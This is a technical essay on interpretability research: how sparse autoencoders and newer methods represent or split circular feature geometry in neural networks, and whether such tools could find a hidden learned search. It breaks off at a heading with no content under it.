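A chess program that looks ahead holds several candidate moves, scores each one, compares the scores to pick the best, and repeats the process from the resulting positions. Of these operations, comparison has the clearest counterpart on a curve. Haiku's boundary heads compare two quantities by rotating one curve onto another, and later layers compare the space left on the line with the length of a word. Both check a quantity against a limit, whereas the chess program compares rival options. Gurnee and colleagues considered whether Haiku might check every likely next word and shift probability from the words that don't fit to the line break. Haiku's predictions did not fit this pattern when they compared them with its predictions for the same text without line breaks.

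Belief states come closest to a set of search candidates, because they hold several possibilities and a weight for each in one small subspace. In all the experiments above, the possibilities are about what is producing the text, not about actions the model could take, though a network could presumably store possible moves in the same format. There is less evidence that networks store values for candidates. Feature fields show how a network could store a score for every situation in one activation vector, but the score is part of a search only if the network uses it to choose between candidates.

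None of these studies found a repeated cycle of proposing and evaluating. Haiku refines its character count from one layer to the next, and Llama adds two numbers in essentially one layer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how often it can repeat a step before it produces output. A model that writes out its reasoning can continue over many tokens. In the work on belief updating, however, the network had compressed a repeated procedure into one parallel sum. If a shallow search can be compressed in the same way, someone looking for a loop in the network would not find one.

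## What monosemanticity constraints do to a curved representation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a network without changing it. Its description can break a circle of weekdays into pieces, but the circle remains in the network. A constraint applied during training may instead lead the network to learn a different representation from the start. Most of the evidence concerns SAEs, and basic trigonometry explains why they break circles up.

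### Cutting up a circle

Suppose an SAE has $n$ directions evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and only one of them may be active at a time. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. If all points on the circle are equally common, $\varphi$ varies evenly between $-\pi/n$ and $\pi/n$, so the mean squared error is

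$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi \;=\; \frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

Since every point has length 1, this is also the share of the variation that the SAE misses.

If two neighbouring directions may be active, the fit is exact for any $n$ above two. The sum of the strengths, which many SAEs use as their sparsity penalty, still depends on $n$. A point midway between two directions at right angles needs a strength of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. With directions 18 degrees apart, it needs 0.51 on each, or 1.01 in total. Averaged over the circle, the sum is $\tan(\pi/n)$ divided by $\pi/n$.

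| Directions on the circle | Error with one active | Mean sum of strengths with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 1.273 |
| 7 | 6.4% | 1.073 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1.008 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 1.0003 |

The sum is always at least 1, because steps that add up to a vector of length 1 must have a total length of at least 1. Each further division of the circle therefore lowers a penalty on the sum, but by less and less. A penalty on the number of active directions has a similar effect. If each active direction adds 0.01 to the loss, the SAE does better with one active direction than with two once it has at least 19 directions on the circle.

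If the circle represented the time of the week, each of 20 directions would cover eight hours and 24 minutes. A label such as "Tuesday morning" would be correct, and all 20 would look monosemantic.

### When the strength varies

In the simplest case, trained SAEs tile a circle like this. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a unit circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until the SAEs had dozens of directions. On hollow spheres in more dimensions, SAEs could use at least 10,000.

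Michaud and colleagues then let the length of the vectors vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature could be faint or strong. The SAEs stopped tiling, and the loss levelled off at about two directions per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. They think varying strength is the more realistic case, and the weekday circles support this view, since their stronger points lay further from the centre.

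The regions in which SAE directions are active may explain why this happened. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that every type of SAE has built-in assumptions about these regions. In an SAE with a ReLU or its variant JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each direction, each direction is active on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest directions and sets the rest to zero, so each direction is active in a group of wedges that widen with distance from the origin.

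A flat boundary works badly when the vector's length varies. At length 1, a Tuesday detector with a bias of −0.7 fires only on Tuesday. At length 2, it also fires on Monday and Wednesday, whose readings before the bias rise to 1.25, and at length 0.5 it doesn't fire at all. Moving the boundary doesn't help, because a Tuesday of length 0.5 lies inside the polygon formed by the other six days at length 1, so any straight cut that includes it also includes at least one of them. Four directions without a bias, one for each end of two axes, reconstruct the circle exactly at every length.

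A wedge has the same angle at every length, so a TopK SAE could presumably keep tiling. This is untested, because Michaud and colleagues' results cover only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

Hindupur and colleagues saw the effect of the boundaries in an experiment with clusters of points in a plane, some near zero and some further out. They scored how well each SAE direction's activity matched one cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one, which no straight line could separate from the rest. Directions that fired on the inner cluster also fired on its neighbours. This is a milder failure than the one they describe in a summary of the work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), where they write that a direction "will never activate" for a concept with the wrong shape.

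TopK SAEs had a different weakness because a fixed $k$ is too small for some features or unnecessarily large for others. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

They also designed an SAE without these two assumptions, called SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation vector to a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, but each test input contained only one concept. Bhalla and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later proved that distances to learned points cannot separate features that add together. For example, suppose "Tuesday" occurs in a French text, and the French feature has strength 0.8 and is at right angles to the weekday feature. A learned point near the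 combined vector is then about 0.8 away from the weekday circle. SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variation in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 85% or more for common SAEs.

### Whether tiling crowds out rare features

An SAE has a limited number of directions, so every direction it spends on a common curve is one fewer for everything else. Michaud and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem. Feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, and the SAE's loss on it falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n_i$ directions. For a total of $N$ directions, the best allocation minimises

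$$\sum_i p_i\,n_i^{-\beta}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

At the optimum, adding one more direction must bring the same gain for every feature, so $n_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. Here $p_i$ is assumed to fall with rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so features become rare more quickly when $\alpha$ is larger.

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the SAE keeps using new directions for common features, and the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, an SAE ten times as large finds only five times as many features. Even in a simulation where only the most common feature was a curve with a small $\beta$, an SAE with 100 million directions found just 3 million features.

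Michaud and colleagues don't know which case applies to real SAEs. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, but $\beta$ is effectively infinite when the strength varies, because the loss soon stops falling. To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how often each direction fires in two SAEs for a Gemma model. Frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. But by their own formula the exponent should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case.

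A more direct check is to look for SAE directions that are close together, because fine tiling produces them. Few directions in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had an almost identical neighbour. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 directions had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, a spacing that would take at least 26 directions to cover a flat circle. But when Michaud and colleagues examined one such SAE, the neighbours never fired in 250 million tokens. Many of the directions that did fire responded to single digits or letters, so the researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a curve and then stopped using some of the directions. An SAE for the image model InceptionV1 had more close neighbours, though these could be duplicates.

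Gurnee and colleagues found reassuring evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku that larger dictionaries don't use their spare directions to tile a curve ever more finely. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve of character counts into very similar ranges, which widened along the line in the same way. Some features did split in another way. Three of them cover counts from about 20 to 45, but one responds more strongly to wide lines and another to lines that are nearly full.

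### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE could also represent a curve without tiling it. In subspace capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the whole curve and serves as its coordinate system. Bhalla and colleagues give conditions under which this must happen. Suppose the curve lies in a subspace with $k$ dimensions:

- exactly $k$ of the SAE's directions span that subspace;
- the cosine between any two directions in the whole dictionary, ignoring its sign, is below $1/(2k-1)$;
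- the SAE reconstructs every point on the curve with an error of at most $\lambda$.

Those $k$ directions can then reconstruct the curve by themselves, with an error of at most some constant times $\lambda$.

For a circle, $k$ is 2 and the limit on the cosine is 1/3, so any two directions must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. For the six-dimensional curve of character counts, the limit would be 1/11. An SAE that tiles a circle with 20 directions is far from meeting the condition, because the cosine between neighbouring directions is 0.95.

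The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that picks directions one at a time and can give them negative strengths. An SAE with a ReLU cannot use negative strengths, so it needs at least three directions to represent a circle around zero. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which breaks the second condition. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing a dictionary that would allow capture than for predicting what an ordinary SAE learns.

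To find out what SAEs do learn, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 shapes, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and produced two million training vectors by adding points from four shapes at a time. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 directions, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

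The result depended on the number of active directions. When few were active, the SAEs shattered the shapes, with different directions responding to different parts. With an intermediate number, compact groups of directions spanned whole shapes. When many were active, several redundant directions were active at every point, and the active group changed gradually along the shape. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. It is a form of tiling in which the tiles overlap so much that no single direction or small group corresponds to anything definite.

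The capture score was highest at about four active directions. Four of these shapes together have between ten and eleven dimensions on average, so even the best SAE cannot have captured all four exactly. All 48 shapes together need only about 126 dimensions and would barely fit into the space without superposition, so a real language model is probably a harder case.

To test a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five common types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions each. They measured how many directions it took to reconstruct the curves for concepts such as days, years, ages, colours and temperatures. On average, adding directions kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies. They conclude that current SAEs dilute curves rather than capture them. Some of the excess could come from the ban on negative strengths,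 which can double the number of directions needed, and the averages do not separate this effect from dilution.

Many of the pieces are easy to understand. Different directions responded most strongly to different weekdays. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives two labels from the temperature curve, "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" at the other. The pieces of the curve for years were stranger. Some directions carried information about the decade, while others fired on years with the same final digit. A direction for years ending in 7 has one clear meaning, but it covers many separate points on the curve instead of one stretch.

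Different SAEs agreed poorly on the individual directions, but they agreed much better when Bhalla and colleagues compared only their activity along a given curve. This is what one would expect if the curve comes from the model and the SAE determines how it is divided into directions. The poor agreement on directions is in some tension with the finding that most directions in small SAEs for text-embedding models reappear in larger ones, although that test did not look at curves in particular.

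### Grouping the pieces

If an SAE has cut up a curve, someone could try to work out which pieces belong together from when they are active. Bhalla and colleagues record for each direction only whether it is active ($s_i=1$) or not ($s_i=-1$), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_is_j+\sum_i h_i\,s_i\Big)$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often direction $i$ is active. After adjusting for all the other directions, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if directions $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The adjustment removes indirect links, such as one between two directions that are active together only because each is active with a third.

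The couplings also indicate how an SAE represents a curve. They are positive under capture, where all the directions in the group fire together, negative under shattering, where the directions exclude each other, and mixed under dilution. For example, if 20 directions tile a circle and only neighbours fire together, 20 of the 190 pairs should have positive couplings and the other 170 negative ones. The average sign is then −0.79, close to the −1 of pure shattering.

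Strong couplings between directions, whether positive or negative, suggest that the directions belong to the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with nine directions, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, but the cosine between directions did not. Engels and colleagues had still found weekday circles by clustering directions with high cosines. Their method can work when the tiling is fine enough that neighbouring pieces have similar directions, but it fails under capture, where the directions are nearly at right angles.

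The Ising method, applied to a whole SAE without labels, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts. However, a test on nine directions is small, and the method is weakest under dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. When the couplings have mixed signs, the groups become hard to tell apart. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround until there are tools built for curves.

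### Constraints during training

A penalty on activity should favour tiling the circle, because extra neurons add little to the penalty as long as few fire at once. A penalty on weights applies to every connection, so it should be lower when the circle stays on two neurons than when it is spread over 20.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) directly tested a weight penalty in *Seeing is Believing*. They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They laid out the neurons in a plane and penalized each weight in proportion to its size and to the distance between the two neurons it connected. They also occasionally swapped neurons during training to shorten the connections. The network reached 100% accuracy both with and without these constraints.

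In two of the constrained network's three separate modules, the 59 numbers still formed a circle in two dimensions. In the third, they formed a bow tie in three dimensions. In ordinary networks, researchers need a method such as principal component analysis to find the plane of a circle, but here the circles lay along the neurons' axes because this lowers the penalty. If a circle of radius 1 lies along two axes, the absolute values of a point's coordinates add up to 1.27 on average, compared with about 4.5 if the circle is turned at random in the network's 32-dimensional embedding space.

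Removing one module reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%, so the network needed all three. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting. One would also expect this drop if each shape leaves some answers nearly tied and the other shapes break those ties, as in the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues.

Whether such neurons are monosemantic depends on what counts as a feature. After a ReLU, a neuron that reads one coordinate of a circle responds to about half the 59 numbers. It would score about 0.05 on the ratio Jermyn and colleagues use if each number is a feature, far too low to count as monosemantic, but it could get a perfect score if the whole circle is the feature. In this experiment, sparse weights made the circle easier to see without giving each number its own neuron.

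This is one small network, and the experiment combined sparsity with a preference for short connections. Gao and colleagues have released the weights of their weight-sparse transformers, which would allow a larger test, but none of the circuits they describe involves a circle. They also trained some sparse models together with ordinary ones, using "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. Each bridge works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. If an ordinary model contained a known curve, such as one for character counts, a bridge could show how the sparse model represents it.

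The closest evidence on activity constraints comes from brain-inspired networks. *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) describes the principle that a network should give similar outputs for similar inputs and perpendicular outputs for dissimilar ones, with no negative values. Two nonnegative outputs are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both, so each neuron ends up responding to one stretch of the curve.

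*Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) gives the exact solution for a circle when there are very many neurons. Each neuron's response is a cosine cut off at zero, the same shape as the Tuesday detector's. In *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019), 100 neurons learned to tile a curve made of 71 pictures of a shoe, each rotated five degrees from the last. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) reports the same kind of tiling for points on rings. So a constraint during training can make the network itself tile a circle, which an SAE cannot do.

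However, these networks only have to represent the curve, not compute with it. Tiling could make computation much less efficient. If each of 113 numbers had its own neuron and no two neurons overlapped, all the numbers would be equally far apart, and the neurons' activity would no longer encode their order. The network could still add with a lookup table, but it would need an entry for each of 12,769 pairs. The trigonometric method needs only four products per circle, or 20 for five circles. A network under an activity penalty might therefore keep its circles, tile them with overlapping neurons, or switch to a lookup table.

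Nobody seems to have published a test of this for activity penalties, and the same may well be true for mixture-of-experts models. Modular addition would be a good task because researchers already know what ordinary networks learn from it. They could train pairs of networks, one with the constraint and one without, and compare them at the same accuracy on unseen sums, because otherwise a missing circle might only mean that the constrained network hadn't learned the task. Both networks in a pair should start from the same weights, since *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that circles with a stronger signal at the start are more likely to last.

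That paper also found that a Fourier transform, which separates a pattern into waves of different frequencies, reveals the circles better than principal component analysis. One could then count the circles, measure how much of each circle every neuron covers, and check whether removing a circle ruins the network's answers. In a mixture-of-experts model, one would also have to check whether different experts handle different stretches of a circle, because the choice of expert could tile the circle even if no single neuron showed tiling.

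Judging the effect of a constraint requires a comparison with unconstrained networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that every neuron in an ordinary two-layer network already settles on a single frequency, so finding neurons devoted to one circle would not show that a constraint had worked. The number of circles also varies between training runs. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found between six and eight frequencies in different runs of the same kind of network, so a difference of one or two between a constrained and an unconstrained network would be little evidence of an effect.

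### The complexity tax

A computation may be hard to understand through the pieces of a curve, even if every piece is labeled correctly. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra difficulty a "complexity tax". In Haiku, it arises when someone tries to explain, feature by feature, how the model compares the character count with the line width.

Suppose 20 directions tile a circle of counts and another 20 tile a circle of widths. A full description of an attention head that compares them lists 400 weights, one for each pair. In the geometric description, the head turns one circle by 12 degrees, and the 400 weights follow from that angle. A reader who has only the list would have to notice that each weight depends only on the distance between the two directions. With 100 directions on each circle, the list would have 10,000 weights, but the geometric description would still need only one angle.

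Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem. They saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, and could not tell them apart until they tested them on artificial text with known line widths, because reading the texts that activated them was not enough. But they also credit the features with making the discovery possible. Before they used features, they had used probes to search for a count along a single direction and had made little progress, partly because they did not yet distinguish the count from the line width.

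The evidence suggests that SAEs make curves more complicated to describe, and it gives less support to the more optimistic view that they just split curves into readable pieces. The pieces often are readable, as with days and temperatures, but dilution adds overlapping directions with no simple order, and the repeating features for years don't cover continuous stretches. Analysing a network with an SAE leaves the network's own curves unchanged, and Liu and colleagues saw roughly the same under sparse weights. Activity penalties during training are the least likely to leave curves unchanged, because both the trigonometry and the brain-inspired networks suggest that the neurons themselves may divide up the curve.

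Splitting a curve into separate features would hinder interpretation most when nobody expected the computation that uses the curve. If a learned search represented its candidates' scores along a curve, an SAE might return separate features for low, middling and high scores, each active on texts that seem to have little in common. The weights between these features would implement the comparison that picks the best candidate. Gurnee and colleagues could interpret such weights because they knew the model had to count characters, and they could generate text with any character count. Someone looking for a hidden search would not know what the scores measured, so they could not produce inputs that vary the scores in order.

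## Whether curved representations can be found without knowing them in advance

If researchers know which quantity a curve represents, they can find the curve by labeling many inputs with the quantity's value, averaging the activation vectors for each value, and projecting the averages onto the few directions along which they vary most. Averaging is the most important step, because everything unrelated to the quantity differs between inputs and tends to cancel out. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the curve of character counts this way. Tiblias and colleagues' method also needs a label for every input, as well as a shape to test.

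Without labels, researchers don't know which vectors to average. Trying random planes would not help either, because in the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 small, a random plane captures on average only 2/768, or 0.26%, of the squared length of a vector on the weekday circle. The principal components of all the activation vectors capture whatever varies most across ordinary text, which is unlikely to be the weekday circle because few tokens are weekdays.

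Even a quantity that a model obviously needs can take researchers a long time to find, as the character count did for Gurnee and colleagues. An auditor looking for something unexpected would need a method that finds candidate curves without being told which quantity to look for. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) presents grouping SAE directions by their Ising couplings as an unsupervised way to discover curves, but this still relies on the directions an SAE has already learned. Three newer methods start from different units.

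### Directions that switch on in groups

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the single directions of an SAE with small groups of directions, called blocks. They start from Bhalla and colleagues' formula, in which an activation vector is a sum of points on a few shapes, and add the assumption that each shape lies in a subspace with only $b$ dimensions. An active block $g$ contributes $z_gD_g$, where $D_g$ holds $b$ directions and $z_g$ holds $b$ coordinates. For an activation vector $x$, the aim is to find

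$$\min_z\;\tfrac12\lVert x-zD\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each block with at least one nonzero coordinate.

The vector for a Tuesday in a French text is $0.62u+0.78v+0.8w$. An SAE with exactly these three directions would count three active directions. A block-sparse featurizer would count two active blocks, one for French and one for the weekday, with weekday coordinates (0.62, 0.78). The length of the weekday coordinates shows how strongly the concept is present, and their angle shows which day it is. Rotating $u$ and $v$ within their plane changes the coordinates but not the length, so the penalty doesn't depend on which pair of axes is used. An SAE's penalty encourages splitting the circle into many directions, whereas the block penalty is no higher for representing the whole circle than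 for representing a single point on it.

The objective follows from a simple model of the data. Suppose each block is active with probability $\pi$, its coordinates are then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball $\mathcal{B}_R$ of radius $R$, and the vector contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable coordinates are those that minimise the formula above, with

$$\lambda=\sigma^2\log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{B}_R)\right)$$

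Activating a rarer block therefore incurs a larger penalty. So does activating a block with more dimensions, if $R$ is large enough, because the volume of the ball grows as $R^b$.

Finding the exact minimum is too hard in general, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations:

- The vanilla version learns a separate encoder and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest, but it uses the decoder's directions for encoding and holds the directions within a block at right angles.
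- The group lasso version shortens every block's coordinate vector by a learned amount, which switches off the short ones, and adds a penalty on the sum of the lengths.

All three allow negative coordinates, so two directions are enough for a circle around zero.

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic vectors, each the sum of points from four of 128 known shapes. Half of the shapes were line segments, and the rest were circles, spheres, helices and other curved shapes. Together the shapes need nearly 240 dimensions, but the space had only 128, so the test involved superposition. For each shape, the researchers took the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's variation that block reconstructed. The three versions of the method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, an ordinary SAE scored 0.53, and the best possible score was 0.99.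 This shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but not that they are true of real networks.

### Fewer bits, and how many dimensions

For real activations there are no known shapes to compare with, so Fel and colleagues asked which description takes fewer bits:

$$L=\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L(z)+L(r)+\frac{L(D)}{N}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. The other terms count the bits for the coordinates, for the part of the vector that the blocks miss, and for the dictionary itself, which is shared among the $N$ vectors it describes. Grouping directions into blocks shortens the description mainly by reducing the first term. Specifying which 16 of 4,096 blocks are active takes 148 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the same 48 of 12,288 directions individually takes 449 bits.

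The researchers applied this to DINOv3, a large image model. They allowed an error of 20%, at which simple classifiers reading the activations still worked about as well as before. The Grassmannian version needed fewer bits than an SAE at every size and sparsity they tried, and did best with two to four dimensions per block. The result for the vanilla version is less clear because its best block size was between one and three, and a block of size one is just an SAE direction. The comparison also gave the SAE only one direction for each block in the other methods, so the SAE had fewer directions in total. Fel and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effect than in any exact block size.

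The finding that concepts typically have two to four dimensions depends on using the stable rank to count them. The stable rank is 1 if a block varies along a single direction, and it rises as the variation spreads more evenly across several. The average stable rank stayed near three even when blocks could use up to 16 dimensions. But this measure gives little weight to weak directions. The same paper also reports the effective rank, by which blocks in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions used about ten of the 16 dimensions. The weak directions may matter, since the ripples that let Claude 3.5 Haiku compare character counts with line widths lie outside the plane of greatest variation.

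### From a block to a concept

Earlier researchers had found neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that each detect curved lines within one range of angles. Fel and colleagues found a single block that was active at every angle. As the line rotated, the block's output followed waves with one, two and three cycles per turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variation. When they replaced everything except the slowest wave with noise of the same strength, the second and third waves fell to 0.04% each, so the method does not create these two waves.

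They also found two blocks in DINOv3 that track sunlight and shadow. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving sun and ranked the blocks by how closely each followed the lighting. The featurizer had learned the blocks without labels, but the researchers used a known variable to pick out these two. An auditor without such a variable would have to look through thousands of blocks and guess what each one means. Guessing is easier with images, where a person can see what changes along a curve, than with long texts.

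The causal evidence is limited to images. Fel and colleagues set one block in the image generator SDXL to different values while it generated a pretzel, which changed the pretzel's appearance but still produced a pretzel. They ran the same experiment with hats, men and coffee.

All these networks process images, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language or video less well, because their concepts may overlap, form hierarchies or unfold over time. Other researchers have tried related methods on language models. One of these methods, SMixAE, scored 0.71 on the synthetic test, and 0.85 after Fel and colleagues allowed negative coordinates and selected whole blocks by length. The higher score suggests a way to improve SMixAE, but a synthetic test provides little evidence of how well blocks would describe a language model.

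### Quadratic units

A bilinear autoencoder has no fixed groups. It looks for products of pairs of readings. In the basic form, which Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use, each unit reads the activation vector along two learned directions and multiplies the results:

$$f(x)=(l\cdot x)(r\cdot x)$$

The units are more useful when added together. If $u$ and $v$ span the plane of the weekday circle, the sum $(u\cdot x)^2+(v\cdot x)^2$ is 1 for every weekday (for Tuesday, $0.39+0.61$). The combined unit therefore responds equally to all seven days, which no single direction can do, and its weights identify the plane. Subtracting the squares instead gives a unit that responds positively along one axis and negatively along the other.

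The autoencoder does not rebuild $x$ itself. It rebuilds the table of all products of two entries of $x$, which has about a million entries for a vector with 1,024. Training is still practical because the error can be worked out without writing down the table. If $f$ now stands for the list of all the units' outputs, the squared error is

$$f^\top Kf-2f^\top f+(x\cdot x)^2$$

where $K$ contains the overlaps between units and follows directly from their weights. A penalty also pushes each unit to be active on few inputs. It measures how evenly a unit's activity is spread across inputs, regardless of scale, so a unit cannot reduce it just by making all its outputs smaller.

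Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-0.6B and used the weights to find groups of interacting units. They plotted the activation vectors in the three most important dimensions of each group. They looked at about 50 candidates. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half of the candidates also showed some nonlinear structure, such as a circle for the first digits of years.

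They judged these shapes by eye, and the plots could exaggerate them because each used only the quarter of the inputs with the strongest activity. If a unit's activity rises with distance from the centre of a plane, keeping the strongest quarter of a round, featureless cloud leaves a ring with an empty middle. A ring alone is therefore weak evidence of a curved representation, though a ring with values in a sensible order around it would be much better.

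A follow-up paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), compared three versions of the autoencoder on a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. In the simplest version, each unit is one squared reading. In the middle version, each unit combines a few, and in the freest, it can combine any number. The freer versions had lower error in every layer tested. Dooms and colleagues conclude that multi-dimensional structure is common, but each version includes the simpler ones as special cases, so the freer versions should fit better whether or not such structure is common.

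The number of dimensions also depended on the version. In the middle version, five dimensions captured most units well, and many units needed only one. In the freest version, most units used nearly all the dimensions available. So small, readable shapes appeared only when the autoencoder was constrained to produce them. When the researchers varied the sparsity penalty, individual units matched by only 15–50% between autoencoders, but the overall structure matched by more than 90% for similar penalties. As with SAEs, different runs seem to find the same structure and divide it differently.

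Neither paper tests whether changing a unit changes the model's output as the unit's shape predicts, and both leave this to future work. Unrestricted nonlinear maps can find any algorithm in any network. Restricting the units to quadratic functions gives some protection against this problem, but it does not replace testing the effect of changing them.

### Splitting the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. Goodfire's reason is that activations are the inputs and outputs of a computation, and reading them does not directly explain it. Methods of this kind look for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible. Most of the parts should also be unnecessary on any given input.

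In principle, this method avoids assuming any shape for a feature. Suppose a layer rotates the weekday circle by three days. The simplest piece of a weight matrix reads along one direction and writes along another, and two such pieces, reading along perpendicular axes, can perform the whole rotation. Seven pieces, one per day, could also do it, but each would have to be scaled by 2/7 for them to add up to the original weights. The Monday piece would then produce only 29% of the correct output for Monday, so the other six would still be needed. Requiring the pieces to add up therefore discourages the kind of tiling that SAEs produce. It does not make the two pieces meaningful individually, since any other pair of perpendicular axes would work equally well, and someone would still have to notice that they belong together.

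This argument covers only a single linear step. In practice, the method works on a small language model, including its attention layers, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes as historically difficult for SAEs and similar methods. The researchers also traced how the important pieces interact on particular prompts. They identified these pieces using adversarial ablation, which looks for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unnecessary ones. Ordinary ablation can be misleading if, for example, two pieces cancel each other, because removing both changes nothing while removing one changes the output. The adversarial version proved important for finding the pieces that mattered. None of this is direct evidence that the method keeps curved computations whole, and a network with a known rotation inside it would be a better test.

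### What each method would miss

| Method | Main assumption | What it could miss or split |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | An activation vector is a sum of points from a few small subspaces | Features with more dimensions than a block, and codes whose meaning depends on length |
| Bilinear autoencoders | A limited set of pairwise products describes the activation vector | The difference between a vector and its opposite, and patterns that need more than pairwise products |
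| Parameter decomposition | Each input needs only a few simple pieces of the weights | Computations that use many pieces at once |

The limit on block size matters for search because some structures need many dimensions. A belief about which of 20 states a process is in takes 19 dimensions, and separate scores for 20 candidate moves would take 20. If researchers choose a block size that suits the average concept, they will probably split such a structure into several blocks, much as an SAE splits a circle. Parameter decomposition could also have trouble with the move scores if the network updates them all at once using many pieces of its weights.

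A less serious problem is that bilinear units give the same value to an input and its negative. January and July are opposite each other on the month circle, so a unit that depends only on this plane gives both the same value. Once researchers have found the plane, they can separate the two months with an ordinary projection onto it.

An onion code would be harder to find. All its positions use the same token directions, so a block-sparse featurizer might find the subspace they share. But the length of the block would mostly reflect the first token in the sequence, and a plot of the block would not show how to peel off the layers.

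Rare mechanisms are hard to find with any of these methods. A block or bilinear unit that is almost never active does little to reduce the average error, so training may not create one. Parameter decomposition has an advantage because its pieces must add up to all the weights, so they include the weights of inactive mechanisms. But without inputs that activate a mechanism, the method has little basis for separating its weights from the rest.

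### Using the methods during training

Researchers have so far used these methods mainly to describe trained networks, but each suggests a constraint on training. The group lasso penalty is the easiest to adapt. Developers could divide a layer's neurons into small groups and penalize the sum of the lengths of the groups' activation vectors. If four neurons represent a circle, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, an ordinary penalty on activity averages 1.27. The group penalty is exactly 1 if all four neurons are in one group, which favors keeping the circle together. Dividing the circle among more neurons within the group could still lower the penalty. The constraint would then be one concept per group instead of one per neuron. Developers would have to choose the group size in advance, and a concept that needs a larger group would still spread over several.

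The bilinear approach could be built into a network's architecture. Many language models, including Llama, already multiply pairs of readings in their MLP layers. According to Dooms and Gauderis, removing the activation function from one reading in each pair has a negligible effect on accuracy. A network built this way would compute quadratic functions that researchers could analyse directly from its weights, although each function could still have more than one meaning.

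Parameter decomposition could in principle also be used during training, by building the network from simple pieces and penalizing the number of pieces needed for each input. The result would resemble a mixture-of-experts model with very small experts. Its computations might be easier to separate, but one of them could still be a learned search.

### Tests with something hidden

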